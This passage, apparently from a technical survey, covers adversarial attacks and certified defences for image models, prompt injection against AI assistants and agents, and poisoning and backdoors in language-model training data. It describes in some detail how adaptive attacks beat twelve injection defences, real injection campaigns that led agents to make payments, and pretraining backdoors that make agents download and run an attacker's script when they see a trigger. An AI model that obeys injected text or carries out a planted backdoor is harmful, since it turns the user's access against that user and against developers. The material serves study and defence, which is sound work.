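However, adaptive attacks take skill and time, and two teams may put different amounts of effort into attacking the same defence. Croce and colleagues therefore combine them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes versions of projected gradient descent and a black-box search that needs no gradient. Their benchmark, RobustBench, generally excludes defences that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimisation loop for each input, unless they come with a proof. Anyone can submit a stronger attack, and the public leaderboard shows the lowest robust accuracy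 found for each model. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still gets right under attack, or 100 per cent minus the measured robust error.

A second evaluation changed the results for several defences on the leaderboard. The leaderboard's main test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten categories, including horses, ships and trucks, and limits the attacker's changes to each colour value to 8/255. One defence from 2020, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of a network, scored 18.5 per cent against AutoAttack and 7.4 per cent against a longer search. An adaptive attack reduced a related model's score to 0.16 per cent.

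A defence from 2021 added a component to a network and seemed to raise its robust accuracy, meaning its accuracy on images crafted to cause errors, from 66.56 to 71.28 per cent. Testers then crafted images to fool the original network and tried them on the defended one. The defended network's robust accuracy fell to 64.20 per cent, lower than the original's.

Something similar happened in 2024 with MeanSparse, a component that suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals. Adding it to the best network then available raised that network's score against AutoAttack from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent. An attack that replaced the component with a smooth stand-in reduced the score to 73.10 per cent, just below that of the original network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of 186 defended models, ranks them by AutoAttack alone and so still lists the MeanSparse version as the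 most robust.

### Defences with a proof

A certified defence guarantees mathematically that no change to an input within some limit will alter the model's answer. The guarantee also covers attacks within that limit that nobody has invented yet. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), methods that check a network exactly were practical in 2019 only for networks of moderate size. Randomized smoothing, the approach studied in the paper, works with a network of any size.

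Randomised smoothing builds a new model g out of an existing model f. To classify an image, g makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, asks f to classify them all and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If f gives the leading answer on a share p_A of noisy copies and the runner-up on a share p_B, then g's answer cannot change as long as the attacker's total change is smaller than

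R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, as in the formula for spheres. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. A total change of 1.0 could mean changing one pixel value from black to white, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each.

The proof rests on a picture of the noisy copies as a cloud around the image. When the attacker moves the image, the cloud moves with it. Suppose there are only two possible answers and 99 per cent of the cloud gets the right one. The defender does not know where the other 1 per cent lies, so the proof assumes the worst arrangement, in which a flat boundary separates the two answers and the attacker moves the cloud straight towards it. After a move of length d, the share that still gets the right answer is

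Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.99) − d / σ).

With σ = 0.5 and d = 1, this is Φ(2.33 − 2), or about 63 per cent, so the right answer still wins the vote. It keeps winning until d reaches 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. Any other arrangement of the 1 per cent would be better for the defender. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

More noise gives a larger radius but makes the picture harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues tested the method in 2019 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories:

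| Size of change | Right answer guaranteed | Right answer without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These changes are small. If an attacker altered every value in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels by 4/255, the usual limit in tests on ImageNet, the total change would be about 6.1, twice the largest in the table. A certificate doesn't cover cropping a picture or putting a sticker on the object, unless the resulting change falls within the radius. It guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so a smoothed model can be provably consistent in calling a dog a cat. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from many noisy copies, and the guarantee holds with very high probability instead of certainty.

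Networks with proven robustness to limited changes in each pixel have been less accurate than networks without such proofs. A 2020 network on the RobustBench leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24 per cent on CIFAR-10, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 32.64 per cent. Its true robust accuracy must lie between these two figures, which is an unusually narrow range. But it classifies only 44.73 per cent of ordinary images correctly, and the best network of that year without a proof had a measured robust accuracy of 65.87 per cent.

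### How robust image models are in 2026

The best model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard in 2026 dates from 2024 and is by Bartoldson and colleagues. It classifies 93.68 per cent of ordinary test images correctly and 73.71 per cent of the same images under attack. The undefended network on the list scores 94.78 per cent on ordinary images and zero under attack. Bunzel found in July 2026 that the leaderboard's newest entries dated from 2024. The table gives each year's model with the highest accuracy under attack.

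| Year | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2022 | 91.58% | 65.79% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

A model that is not on the list has since done slightly better. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 95.76 per cent ordinary accuracy and 74.97 per cent robust accuracy against AutoAttack, using a different type of network and a longer training run. After about eight years of work, an attacker who knows the weights can still make the best models fail on roughly a quarter of these images.

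Some of that quarter are not real errors. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that about 10 per cent of all the attacked images no longer matched their labels. For example, the attack had changed one picture labelled "horse" so much that people disagreed with the label. Such images do not belong in B(x), because their right answer has changed. People would score about 90 per cent on this test, so that is a fairer target than 100.

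On ImageNet, with the smaller limit of 4/255, the best entry in Croce and colleagues' guide has an ordinary accuracy of 78.62 per cent and a robust accuracy of 59.68 per cent. It comes from a paper first posted in December 2023. Wang and colleagues' billion-weight model, which is not in the guide, reached a robust accuracy of 71.0 per cent in 2024.

The leaderboard understates how much ordinary accuracy defended models lose. On CIFAR-10 the defended model seems to lose only about one percentage point, and on ImageNet it beats the undefended network, which scores 76.52 per cent. But the undefended networks on the lists are older and smaller than the defended ones. Bunzel compared defended models with the best ordinary ones, which reach 99.50 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 91.00 per cent on ImageNet. The leading defended models score about 6 and 12 points lower. Part of the difference comes from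 the choice of network. When Bunzel compared ImageNet models with ordinary versions of the same design, the average loss was 8.5 points.

The undefended network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard fails on every attacked image. If the best ordinary model does too, the 2024 defended model makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers send more than about 7 per cent of the images. If one attacked image could do serious harm, the defended model would be the better choice at a much lower percentage.

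### Models that take both images and text

Many newer systems are vision-language models, which take a picture and text as input and can describe the picture or answer questions about it. Their size makes adversarial training harder to use. Developers often build them by connecting a language model to an already trained image network whose weights they leave fixed. *Dithering Defense* (2026) notes that adversarially training the image network of one such system, PaliGemma, would require retraining the entire model.

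The defence proposed in the paper dithers the picture before the model receives it. Dithering, an old printing technique, reduces a picture to a few brightness levels and passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours, so that the picture still looks right from a distance. This can erase small, carefully chosen changes and requires no access to the model's weights. Because dithering involves rounding, its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The decisive test for any defence of this type is an attack that replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation.

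Another option is to leave most of the model unchanged and train a small set of additional inputs, called prompts, that steer it. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) trains the prompts on 16 photographs per category, with attacks limited to 1/255. On photographs of pets, the defended model had a robust accuracy of 68.93 per cent at the larger limit of 4/255. The test used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, both of which follow the gradient, and left out the black-box search, which can expose a hidden gradient. The figure is therefore not comparable with the RobustBench scores, and a full test could lower it.

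## Text that language models mistake for instructions

An attacker can mislead a language model with an ordinary English sentence, whereas fooling an image model usually requires calculation. In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in text that a language model reads on another person's behalf, such as an email or a web page. If the model follows them, the attacker gains some control over someone else's system.

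### One sequence of tokens

Before a language model can process text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each a number. An assistant built on such a model typically receives one long sequence of tokens. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's request, then any emails or web pages the assistant has fetched. The model continues the sequence one token at a time.

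Developers label the parts of a model's input with markers that show where the user's message begins or where a document ends, and they train the model to give the developer's instructions priority. But the markers are tokens too, and the model has learned to follow them only from examples. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions, because it only ever predicts the next token. The NCSC published the essay in December 2025.

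Jason Gibson, a history professor in the United States, used this weakness to catch students who had handed their work to a chatbot. His assignment on the industrial revolution contained a line in white letters, invisible on the page, that asked for an irrelevant mention of Madagascar. According to Infostart's *Rejtett parancsokkal is vezérelhető a mesterséges intelligencia, és súlyosak a következmények* (2026), a Hungarian news report, 32 of the 35 students' answers mentioned Madagascar. This shows how a model can act on text that its user never saw, although it was not a controlled test.

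### Who wrote what

Suppose Anna asks an assistant to summarise her morning's email. One message comes from a caterer, who has hidden a line in it asking AI assistants to describe the firm as the best in town. The model receives all of the following in one sequence:

| Text | Author | May the author instruct the assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| A rule to keep summaries short and accurate | The developer | Yes |
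| A request to summarise the morning's email | Anna | Yes, within the developer's rules |
| A list of sandwiches and prices | The caterer | No |
| A hidden request for praise | The caterer | No |

If the model obeys the last line, Anna reads that the caterer is the best in town and takes this for her assistant's own assessment. A rival caterer may also lose an order. The caterer does not need Anna's password, because the assistant carries out the caterer's command with the access Anna has given it.

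The damage grows with what the assistant can do. If it can also send email from Anna's account, an attacker could hide a line telling it to email them a copy of her contact list. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because the attacker tricks it into using privileges that the attacker lacks.

Whether an assistant should obey a sentence depends on who wrote it and what the user wants, not just on its wording. For example, an email from Anna's manager may ask her to book a room for Thursday. If Anna asks for a summary of the email, the assistant should report the request without acting on it, but if she has told it to handle her manager's requests, it should book the room. The assistant could not learn who wrote a new message, or what Anna wants done with it, from more examples of ordinary email.

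### Injection and jailbreaking

In jailbreaking, users try to get a model to do something its developer has forbidden, such as give instructions for a weapon. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from prompt injection, in which the attacker works against the user's intentions rather than the developer's. Jailbreaks mostly threaten the public, through the harmful material the model may produce, while injections threaten particular people, because an assistant might delete their files or send out their private data.

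A company can respond to a jailbreak by closing the attacker's account, but a prompt injection runs through the victim's account, so closing it would not stop the attacker.

Developers blur the distinction between attacks by users and attacks through third-party content by calling both "prompt injection." OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document for one of the company's models, calls a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions "direct" prompt injection and commands in third-party content "indirect" prompt injection. The user is an innocent victim only in the indirect kind.

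### Why the database comparison misleads

The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. A carelessly written website might build a command by pasting whatever a visitor types into a sentence like "find the customer named ___". A visitor who types a name followed by punctuation and another command can make the database carry out that command too.

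Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately. The command is already fixed when the text fills the blank, so the database treats the text as a name whatever it contains. David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites.

Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) points out that the NCSC once suggested prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future". David C now considers the comparison dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a similar fix. A language model has no separate channel for the visitor's text. Developers can mark that text as data or train the model to ignore commands in it, but these measures only make the model less likely to obey them. David C therefore calls the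 model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises against using one in a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

This argument shows that current models offer no guarantee like the one a parameterised query gives. It doesn't establish a minimum success rate for attacks, so training might still make success very rare.

The missing boundary causes trouble even when the attacker gives no command. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) describes how researchers from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois and the company Largosoft demonstrated this in July 2026. An agent, a model that can take actions, relies on punctuation to tell one piece of data from another, such as a sender's name from the body of a message. An ordinary program reads that punctuation by strict rules, but a model interprets it approximately, so false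 details in one field can pass for another field. In one demonstration, a planted product review caused web agents to click a button that bought the product instead of opening more reviews. A defence that looks for hidden instructions can miss this attack because the text contains none.

### Twelve defences under attack

By 2025, researchers had published many defences that seemed to stop nearly every injection or jailbreak. Nasr and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, suspected that the tests were too easy, because most used a fixed list of old attacks or an automatic attack that was not adapted to the defence. They chose 12 defences and designed attacks for each, as others had already done for defences of image models.

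The defences were of four types. The first adds wording to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the outside text. The second trains the model on examples of attacks, and the third uses another model to detect suspicious text. The fourth relies on a secret. One defence of this type, MELON, runs the assistant a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the assistant tries to take the same action both times, the outside text probably caused it.

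The attacks all followed the same loop: propose a text, score how well it works, keep the best attempts and revise them. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient methods estimate which change of wording would help most. They are less reliable than for images, because a word cannot change by 1 per cent as a pixel can, and a small change in wording may have an unpredictable effect.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks, rewarding it when they succeed. Each case had 32 sessions of five attempts.
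- Search uses a language model to rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, without training it.
- More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges, watching the assistant's actions as it responded to their texts.

The table gives the success rates of the automatic attacks.

| Defence | Type | Attack it should stop | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Added wording | Injection | Above 95% |
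| Prompt Sandwiching | Added wording | Injection | Above 95% |
| RPO | Added wording | Jailbreaking | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Jailbreaking | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter | Injection | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret | Injection | 100% |
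| MELON | Secret | Injection | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

On fixed lists of attacks, success rates had been as low as 1 per cent against the first two and 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign. The human competitors beat every challenge they faced. On a selected subset, they collectively succeeded in all cases, while the search method succeeded in 69 per cent. That is a demanding comparison for one program, because hundreds of people were working on the same problem.

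The filters failed partly because many successful texts looked like routine office procedure. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate mail. The trained models had learned from attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues point out that successful adversarial training of image models instead uses new attacks throughout training.

The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. The researchers also set no tight limit on computing power and gave the search method the filters' confidence scores, which a real attacker might not see. They accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. But the experiment undermines the near-zero figures, which had measured resistance to old attacks and gave little evidence of how the defences would fare against someone prepared to write new ones.

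### Limiting what the model can do

Developers can also assume that some injections will succeed and limit the harm they do. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger cannot open Anna's files or send mail in her name, so her assistant should be unable to do either while reading a stranger's email. Ordinary software enforces the rule, so the email's wording cannot override it.

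A more flexible version attaches labels to data. Systems such as the one in *AgentArmor* (2025) give each item a level of integrity, meaning how far to trust it, and a level of confidentiality. Information may pass from a source s to a destination d only if

integrity(s) ≥ integrity(d) and confidentiality(s) ≤ confidentiality(d).

The address for a payment requires high integrity, so the assistant cannot take it from the caterer's email, which has low integrity. Anna's contact list has high confidentiality, so the assistant cannot copy it into a message to a stranger.

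CaMeL, a design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, separates the plan from the data. It works in three steps:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. A second model, which cannot take any actions, reads the untrusted text and extracts the values the program needs, such as a date.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from and checks the security rules before every action.

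A command in an email cannot add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never reads the email. The command can still corrupt a value. The second model has to read the caterer's email to summarise it, so the caterer could get praise into Anna's summary. The caterer could not make the assistant send her contacts anywhere. *CARI* (2026) lists several related designs, including Progent, which lets developers set an agent's privileges for each tool, and IsolateGPT, which runs untrusted extensions in separate compartments.

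These protections make assistants less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a simulated office with email, banking and travel bookings, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. Some requests are hard to plan in advance. If Anna asks her assistant to do whatever is on the to-do list in an email, the steps depend on text that the planning model may not see.

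Filters can interfere more with ordinary work. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, adding the filter PIGuard to the small model GPT-4o-mini cut its success on ordinary GitHub programming tasks from 65 to 30 per cent, though the model did slightly better on shopping tasks. PIGuard blocked every attack on a fixed list but let through 11.7 per cent of the new ones, compared with 42.8 per cent without a defence.

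*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar loss for the larger GPT-4o, which completed 61 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks while under attack but only 32 per cent with a detector added. Repeating the user's request raised the figure to 70 per cent. This is an easy way to keep an assistant on task, but Prompt Sandwiching uses the same method, and the adaptive attack defeated it more than 95 per cent of the time. Some of the failures are not evidence about either the model or the defence, because the injected text had replaced information the task required, such as the details of a bill.

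Training a model to resist injected instructions can also make it worse at following legitimate ones. *PromptArmor* (2025) left SecAlign, a training-based defence, out of its comparison because the trained model followed instructions poorly on AgentDojo even without an attack.

### Success rates in 2026

Developers now publish injection test results in the safety documents for new models, and the figures have improved quickly. Many use a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. In November 2025, a single strong attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6 per cent with ten attempts and 63 per cent with 100. Competing models had rates as high as 92 per cent.

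If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate after k attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)ᵏ, or 38 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after 100. The measured rate rose much more slowly, which suggests that the model was consistently resistant to some attacks and vulnerable to others.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that by July 2026 the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. In September, OpenAI reported 8.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra after the same number of attempts, compared with 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's test used 1,810 selected attacks from contests held in 2026, so its results are not directly comparable with those from November.

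OpenAI trained the model against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, much as Nasr and colleagues would recommend. On OpenAI's internal test, the share of indirect attacks that failed rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, so the share that succeeded fell by a factor of about 18. An attacker with different methods might do better, because GPT-Red also supplied the test.

The success rate of prompt injection also depends heavily on what the model is doing. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with additional safeguards.

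Opus 5 did far better in a web browser. With one safeguard scanning incoming text and another blocking dangerous actions, no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios. Without them, the success rate was 3.7 per cent. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the result with safeguards would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent. A rate that low could still matter, because an attacker who puts a command on a popular web page may reach thousands of assistants.

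### Attacks outside the laboratory

Google and the security company Forcepoint have both searched the public web for hidden commands. Google's researchers, who could draw on two to three billion pages a month, found that malicious examples rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Some commands were meant to steal passwords or trigger payments. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that others were pranks or harmless requests, such as telling the assistant to tweet like a bird. Neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites.

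In July 2026, the security company Zscaler described two real campaigns. In one, a site posed as documentation for a programming library and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. Zscaler tested 26 models on the site in an isolated environment, and four made the payment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. In the other, a site impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Two models judged it genuine, but none did when Zscaler also showed them the real one.

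Some such text comes from companies rather than criminals. Alibaba Cloud sent visiting AI agents prompts to obtain local data and the agents' operating instructions as part of its measures against abuse, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). In December 2026, the company said it would stop sending these prompts.

In 2025, researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that an attacker could exploit by sending one email containing a hidden command. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email as a relevant source and follow the command to leak information. Infostart notes that the recipient didn't need to click a link or open an attachment.

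The largest theft known to have involved an AI tool is harder to classify. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to the company's initial report, which The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises, a fake recruiter persuaded an engineer in September to download an "assignment" containing malicious code. On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two other engineers' devices. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to launch the theft.

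Accounts differ on what the tool gave the attackers. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) refers to the engineers' wallets instead of their devices. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group, and the sister of North Korea's leader rejected the accusation. Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, but neither The Block nor ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* reports that they injected text into anything the tool read. They may have given it orders from the stolen computer, in which case it followed real instructions from someone it mistook for an authorized user.

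UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack* reports that the security executive Ori Segal called the use of the company's own AI tool a new aspect of the attack and said the other steps had not required a language model. The tool could not have helped the attackers with that step without access to the other engineers' systems, regardless of how they controlled it.

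## Corrupted training data and altered weights

A command hidden in an email affects an assistant only while the email is in its context. Text that an attacker slips into a model's training data has a longer-lasting effect, because it shapes the weights that every later user relies on. Security researchers call this attack poisoning.

Some attackers poison training data to make the model useless to everyone. Others want to cause one specific error, such as filtering out a particular email. An attacker can also plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as an odd phrase.

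### An attack on a spam filter

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a free filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times. The filter learns from the mail its users receive, so anyone who can send them email can add to its training data. It gives each word a score between 0 and 1:

score = (share of spam with the word) / (share of spam with the word + share of good mail with the word)

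The filter adjusts the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, then combines the scores of the words that most strongly indicate spam or good mail into a score for the whole message. It labels the message spam if this score is above 0.9, good if it is 0.15 or below, and "unsure" otherwise.

The attackers sent spam containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. Suppose a filter has learned from 5,000 good messages and 5,000 spam messages, and a word appears in 10 of the good messages and none of the spam. The word's score before adjustment is 0. After the filter learns from 101 attack messages that contain the word, it appears in 101 of 5,101 spam messages, or 1.98 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent of good messages. Its score rises to 0.91, so the word now makes a good message look more like spam.

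Adding 101 messages to a training collection of 10,000 made the filter misfile 36 per cent of good mail. The added messages used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. Most people would switch off such a filter, and then all the spam would get through. The added messages made up only 1 per cent of the collection, but a far larger share of its words. At 2 per cent, they contained 6.4 times as many words as the entire original collection, which would be easy to notice.

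An attacker can also target one email. A contractor who wants a rival's bid to disappear can send the customer spam that mentions the rival's name, products and staff. In a test with 20 target emails, an attacker who guessed 30 per cent of the words in the target changed how the filter classified it 60 per cent of the time. The attack need not affect the customer's other mail, so nobody has much reason to investigate.

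The researchers also tried measuring each message's effect before letting the filter learn from it. They trained small filters with and without the message, and discarded any message that made the filters misfile much more good mail. In a small trial, this defence caught every word-stuffed message and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It missed the messages aimed at a single future email, because they did no damage until that email arrived.

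### How general damage grows

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied general damage in language models. They trained matched models with and without a share ε of corrupted text, and compared their perplexity on clean text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

increase ≈ C · εᵃ,

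where C and a are numbers fitted to the results. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training.

In smooth mathematical models of training, the damage generally grows with the square of ε, the amount of poisoned data. Training brings the weights close to a minimum of the loss. A little poison moves them a distance proportional to ε, and near a smooth minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance. Cutting the poison to a hundredth would then cut the damage to a ten-thousandth.

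Halder and colleagues suggest that rare, extreme examples break this rule. These examples carry useful information, some of which is lost if training limits their influence, but without that limit poison also has more influence. In their simplified version of this trade-off, a number q increases as extreme examples become rarer. The exponent is q/(q + 2) if the number of examples is comparable to the number of weights, and 2 − 2/q if examples are far more plentiful. With q = 3, the exponents are 0.6 and 1.33, so cutting the poison to a hundredth would leave about a sixteenth of the damage in the first case and less than a four-hundredth in the second. The link between this simple model and real language models is still a hypothesis, but it offers a reason why small amounts of poison could do more harm than the smooth theory predicts.

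### 250 documents

Researchers had usually assumed that planting a backdoor also required a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, which are mostly weights, and trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens.

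The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document began with a snippet of ordinary writing, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

With 100 documents the attack failed, but with 250 it worked at every size. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so the poison amounted to

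250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens,

which is 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion tokens in the largest run. A share of 0.1 per cent would have required 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 such documents.

The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples. The trigger's rarity probably also helps the attack, because training on clean text that never contains the trigger does little to make the model unlearn its response to the trigger.

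The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The 250-document result covers only gibberish output, a behaviour that is simple to plant and easy to notice. The researchers also measured the backdoor before the post-training that turns a language model into an assistant, and did not test whether it would survive that stage.

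### From planted text to harmful actions

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by poisoning only the first round of training, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download a script from the attacker's address and run it. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time, so one fixed command would allow almost any kind of damage.

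They tried two triggers. One was a string of unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing "anthropic", the name of an AI company. Such a path might appear on that company's computers without any action by the attacker. About 500,000 poisoned documents made up 0.1 per cent of the training text. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries.

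| Parameters | File path as trigger | Unusual string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Agents trained without poisoned data never issued the command. The success rate per attempt is lower than these figures, but a widely used agent would encounter the trigger many times.

The attack's success depended heavily on the form of the poisoned documents. Some stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a routine software fix, and others were transcripts of an agent obeying it. In the largest model, with the file path as trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.7 per cent of prompts with prose and 3.2 per cent with transcripts. Hu and colleagues think that the model learns a supposed fact from prose, and later training never corrects it, while transcripts teach a habit that later examples overwrite.

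With only 2,500 documents and the unusual string, the rate fell to 1.4 per cent in a single training run. The figure of 250 therefore doesn't apply to this harder task, at least in models of this size. The success rate rose with model size, but even the largest of these models is far smaller than a commercial one. Nobody has published the same test at commercial scale.

Later training can remove some backdoors. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the attackers poisoned 90 of the 4,500 examples (2 per cent) that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The model then complied with harmful requests more than 90 per cent of the time when the trigger was present. A round of clean preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer, disabled the backdoor. Hu and colleagues used preferences from the same public collection, but their attack's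 success rate fell only from 92.0 to 91.3 per cent, possibly because the collection deals with harmful requests, which the refusal backdoor targeted, and has little to do with running commands in particular folders.

### Getting into the training data

These experiments put the poison directly into the training text. A real attacker would have to post it online and hope that developers collect and keep it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely that is for comments on ordinary web pages. They looked for comment sections in 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, and ran pages with planted comments through the software that prepared an open training set.

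About 3.4 per cent of pages had comments. On those pages, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of the resulting documents passed the filters for format, language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page would succeed was therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent.

To get 250 documents into the training set, an attacker would have to try posting to about 190,000 pages, which software could feasibly do automatically. Advertisements would not work, because their content usually loads separately and never reaches the archived text.

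That calculation combines two kinds of poisoned text. The planted comments were readable questions and answers of about 38 words, whereas the documents in the 250-document experiment were long and full of gibberish. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. They edited stored copies of pages instead of posting on live sites, so their estimate doesn't account for moderators and spam blockers.

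They also tested whether planted claims would change a model's preferences, for instance towards Citroën over Renault. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1 per cent of tokens raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points, of which only 2.6 remained after clean post-training. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, 7.4 of 18.6 points remained. Larger models lost more of the poison's effect, the opposite of what happened with the command-running agents. The planted preference had no trigger, so ordinary training examples may have been more likely to correct it.

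### How poison differs from bad data

Training data always contains mistakes, but those made by careless labellers push the model in many directions and partly cancel out. An attacker who poisons the data chooses examples that all push the model the same way, so a few can be enough to change its behaviour.

Poisoned training examples may be labeled correctly. The word-stuffed messages sent to SpamBayes really were spam, so even a perfect check of the labels would not have caught any of them.

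Tests also tend to reveal ordinary bad data, because such data affects common inputs, but a random test can easily miss a backdoor, which affects only inputs that contain the trigger. The rare misspelling that got spam past a filter is an example. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5 per cent on five standard tests of general ability, and the clean model averaged 58.3 per cent.

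A developer would remove the problem by replacing the poisoned documents with clean ones, but the 250-document experiment showed that adding more clean documents may not be enough. The developer therefore has to find the poisoned documents or limit their effect on the model.

### Defences and their gaps

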